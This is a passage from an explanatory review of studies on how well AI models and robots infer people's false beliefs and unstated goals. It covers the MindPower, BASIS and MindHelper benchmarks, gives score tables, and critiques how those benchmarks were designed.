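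Assuming that people are more rational than they are can lead an observer to misjudge what they value. Suppose someone values their phone at $500 but dislikes risk, so they pay $60 a year to insure it against a 5% chance of loss. An observer who assumed that they were minimising their average cost would infer that losing the phone would cost them at least $1,200.

Liu and colleagues also tested inferences from choices, using an experiment by Jern and colleagues. Participants saw 47 choices that another person had made between groups of sweets, and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. For example, giving up two other sweets to get it is stronger evidence than taking it when there was no alternative. In another version, the options were electric shocks. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks.

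However, the people in this experiment treated others as almost perfectly rational, so GPT-4o may have matched their inferences by making the same mistake. Baker and colleagues' concern about machines that copy human judgement applies here too. People might also have predicted the gambles badly. Liu and colleagues did not test this, but they cite earlier research in which people underestimated how much risk influenced others.

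These models date from 2024 or earlier, and more recent studies only partly address whether newer ones make the same mistake. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared real people's lottery choices with choices simulated by GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini. Both models were less accurate in Chinese than in English, although Chinese was closer to the participants' everyday language, and o1-mini was more robust than GPT-4o. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger or more advanced models give more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often give rational answers in tasks about beliefs. That study tested the models' own choices, and a model could choose as people do but still predict other people's choices badly.

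### Videos of people failing

Before general-purpose models could interpret video, researchers trained specialised programs on recordings of accidents. For *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019) collected "fail" videos from the web and marked when each action stopped going as intended. Epstein and Vondrick (2020) used these videos to learn about goals in *Learning Goals from Failure*. Like Meltzoff's experiments, which they cite, their method used failures to separate what a person does from what the person wants.

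Researchers trained a neural network to judge whether each short clip came before, during or after the moment of failure, and whether the clips were in a sensible order. The training included no descriptions of goals. The network classified 78% of clips correctly, compared with 64% for a network first trained on a large labelled collection of successful actions. Guessing would have scored 33%.

Naming the goal was much harder. The researchers paid annotators to describe what each person was trying to do and what went wrong, and reduced each answer to a subject, verb and object, such as "athlete wins game". They trained a simple decoder to predict these descriptions from the network's output. The decoder's best guess had all three words right only 3.3% of the time, compared with 2.1% when it used the output of the network trained on successful actions.

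The researchers also tried to "auto-correct" failures. A program adjusted the network's internal representation of a failed action until the network classified the action as intentional, then predicted a goal from the adjusted representation. With this adjustment, the true goal was among the five most likely guesses only 1.6 percentage points more often. *Tragedy Plus Time* (2022) went further by training on labels for both the goal and the failure, such as a man trying to hit a ball (the goal) and falling on his face (the failure).

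### Someone looking for an apple

An assistant has to respond to a failure as well as recognise it. *MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 590 scenes in simulated homes. In 390 of them, somebody has a false belief. For example, Alice leaves an apple on the kitchen table, David puts it in the fridge while she is away, and Alice comes back and walks around looking for it. In the other 200, a robot has to infer an unstated goal from clues such as searching or repeated failed attempts. For example, someone who puts a carrot on a chopping board and starts searching the kitchen probably wants a knife.

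The models received a video of each scene or a series of still images from it. They described what had happened and what the people believed, proposed how the robot should help, and listed the actions it should take. Nine trained people did the same tasks, except describing what had happened. The scores compare these answers with reference answers. The first two rows measure similarity in meaning, and the last row gives the percentage of the reference actions that the answer included.

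| Part of the answer | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Small model trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 61.8 | 39.5 | 36.8 | 46.5 |
| Decision | 56.7 | 34.4 | 33.9 | 47.1 |
| Actions | 26.3 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 15.4 |

People did much better than the general-purpose models but still included only about a quarter of the reference actions. There is often more than one good way to help. In the apple scene, the reference answer has the robot walk to the fridge, open it, take out the apple and go to Alice. A helper who instead called out that the apple was in the fridge would score almost nothing. GPT-4o scored 2.9%, but some of its suggestions that didn't match the reference answers may still have been useful.

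The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores. In one scene, a man in a wheelchair tries to reach a distant cup. GPT-4o answered that he meant to open the refrigerator, and a smaller model answered that he was hungry. In kitchen scenes, models tended to predict that people were cleaning up when they were looking for something that somebody else had taken. The models seem to have relied on what people usually do in kitchens and paid too little attention to what the person in the scene was doing. The Kasparov prompts could not have revealed this weakness, because a model could answer them just by knowing the usual goal in each setting.

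### Requests that rest on a mistake

People who use AI assistants often ask for a particular solution without stating their goal. In an example from *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a programmer sees an error message about a missing software package and asks the assistant to reinstall it. The request is sensible given what the programmer believes about the error, but that belief is false. The package is already installed, and the program is running in an environment that cannot find it, so reinstalling it would not help.

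Ruan and colleagues built 390 cases of this kind about programming, personal preferences, culture and education. They asked models to solve each user's problem and, in separate requests, to work out what the user believed. They also tried a combined request, asking the model to infer the user's belief and background and use them in its solution. The table gives average scores out of 100 across the four subjects.

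| Model | User's belief, separate request | Solution, separate request | Solution, combined request | Combined request, with ten turns of earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.6 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.9 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55.9 | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44.5 | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |

All four models gave better solutions when the request told them to consider what the user believed. Extra reasoning does not seem to explain this, since telling GPT-5.6 Sol to think step by step raised its score only to 26.0. When the researchers supplied beliefs and backgrounds from other cases, the solutions got worse on average.

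A model can give competent help with the wrong problem. In one example, a home cook tried to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water, as if it were a stock cube. InternLM suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to make the paste mix in. GPT-5 instead explained that the paste did not belong in the pot and described how to prepare it.

However, every user in *BASIS* is mistaken, so an assistant that distrusted every request would score well. Telling a model to consider the user's beliefs may also hint that those beliefs are wrong. A fairer test would include users who are right and penalise the assistant for correcting them. Language models wrote the scenarios and graded the answers. The main grader was Qwen3.8-27B, one of the models in the table, although people who checked a sample of 300 answers agreed with at least 83% of its grades. *BASIS* does not report how well people would do on the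 task.

Ruan and colleagues examined real conversations between programmers and coding assistants to see how common such requests are. They judged that about 47% of the instructions were incomplete or incorrect, and that the assistants noticed the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. Incomplete instructions don't necessarily rest on a false belief, so the share that do is probably lower than 47%. The 19.1% excludes cases where the assistant only asked for clarification, which is sometimes the best response.

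### Inferring a belief and acting on it

In *BASIS*, it is hard to tell whether a bad solution came from misunderstanding the user or from not knowing how to fix the problem. Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, separated these abilities using tasks that a program can check. In the household tasks, a model reads a full record of who went where, what they saw and which messages they received, then reports where each person thinks various objects are. In another test, the model directs the task by giving instructions, sending messages and exploring.

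The hardest beliefs for the model to report were often outdated ones, such as a person's belief that an apple is still on the table after it has been moved to the fridge. The model's input includes the move, so the model has to separate where the apple is from where the person thinks it is.

| Model | Outdated beliefs reported correctly | Tasks completed, out of 40 | Tasks completed when told the correct beliefs |
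|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9% | 5 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7% | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 40% | 22 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 38 | 37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 37 | 39 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88% | 38 | 40 |

Claude Opus 5.5 completed nearly every task despite getting a third of the outdated beliefs wrong. A plan may depend on only one or two beliefs, or none, so success does not show that a model understood everyone involved.

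The smaller models predicted people's actions accurately but completed few tasks. When given the correct beliefs and asked where a person would look for an object, Qwen3.5-4B was right all 218 times, but it completed only 8 of the 40 tasks with the same kind of help. Qwen3.5-9B was right 216 times and completed one task. In 35 of its 40 attempts, Qwen3.5-9B used up its turns exploring and never gave anyone an instruction.

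A question about a story identifies the person and the object, and makes it obvious that someone's belief matters. An assistant in a kitchen has to notice all of this itself, choose among several ways of helping, and carry one out. It can fail at any of these steps even if it would answer the question correctly.

The researchers found a similar gap in a scheduling task, in which a model had to find the least disruptive times for five meetings from each participant's point of view. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly reported what all 455 participants believed about the calendars but found the best plan for only 309 of them. Qwen3.5-9B got every belief right for 66 participants and found the best plan for 227.

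Most of this gap probably comes from the difficulty of scheduling. In 96% of cases in a slightly larger set, the best plan for the real calendars was also the best plan given the participant's beliefs, so a good scheduler could ignore those beliefs. In the 19 cases where beliefs mattered, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview found the best plan every time, Qwen3.5-27B found it 13 times, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found it 10 times each, and the two smallest models never found it.

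The study ran each test once, so small differences between models may be due to chance. It also had no human participants. It gave the models the goals in advance, so it tested their understanding of beliefs but not whether they could work out what someone wanted.

### When to step in

The models in *MindPower* saw the whole scene before answering, but a household robot has to decide while events unfold. A sequel, *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), connected models to the simulated homes and had them watch events as they happened. The robot should do nothing while Alice is wrong about the apple but busy with something else, and should fetch the apple once her mistake stops her from finding it.

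| System | Helped at the right time, when needed | Stayed out of the way, when not needed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 99.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 86.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1% | 94.3% | 0% |
| MindClaw | 35.7% | 99.9% | 14.4% |

MindClaw, the researchers' own system, keeps one record of where objects are and another of where each person thinks those objects are. Without these records, it completed no tasks.

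The high scores for staying out of the way are misleading, because a robot that never does anything would get 100%. One of the models tested, OneThinker, did just that, and its two timing scores average 50%, only five points below GPT-5.4's average. *MindHelper* also has no human baseline, and some of the right moments to step in may be hard for anyone to spot.

A robot that is unsure whether someone needs help has to weigh two possible mistakes. If p is the probability that the person needs help, stepping in is worthwhile when

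p × benefit of needed help > (1 − p) × cost of unneeded help

If needed help saves someone two minutes and unneeded help wastes one, the robot should step in when p, the probability that help is needed, is above one third. If an unneeded interruption is annoying enough to be as bad as losing eight minutes, p has to be above 80%. Waiting a little longer may show whether Alice needs help, since she will either open the fridge or go on searching.

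The simulated people in *MindHelper* cannot be annoyed by unwanted help. *MindHelper* counts help as necessary whenever a false belief or an unmet goal blocks someone's progress. A robot following that rule would tie the shoelaces of a child who was struggling to learn how, which would get in the way of the learning. The man in the wheelchair might also prefer to reach the cup himself, even if it takes him several attempts. A robot could correctly infer that he wants the cup and still be wrong to hand it to him without asking.
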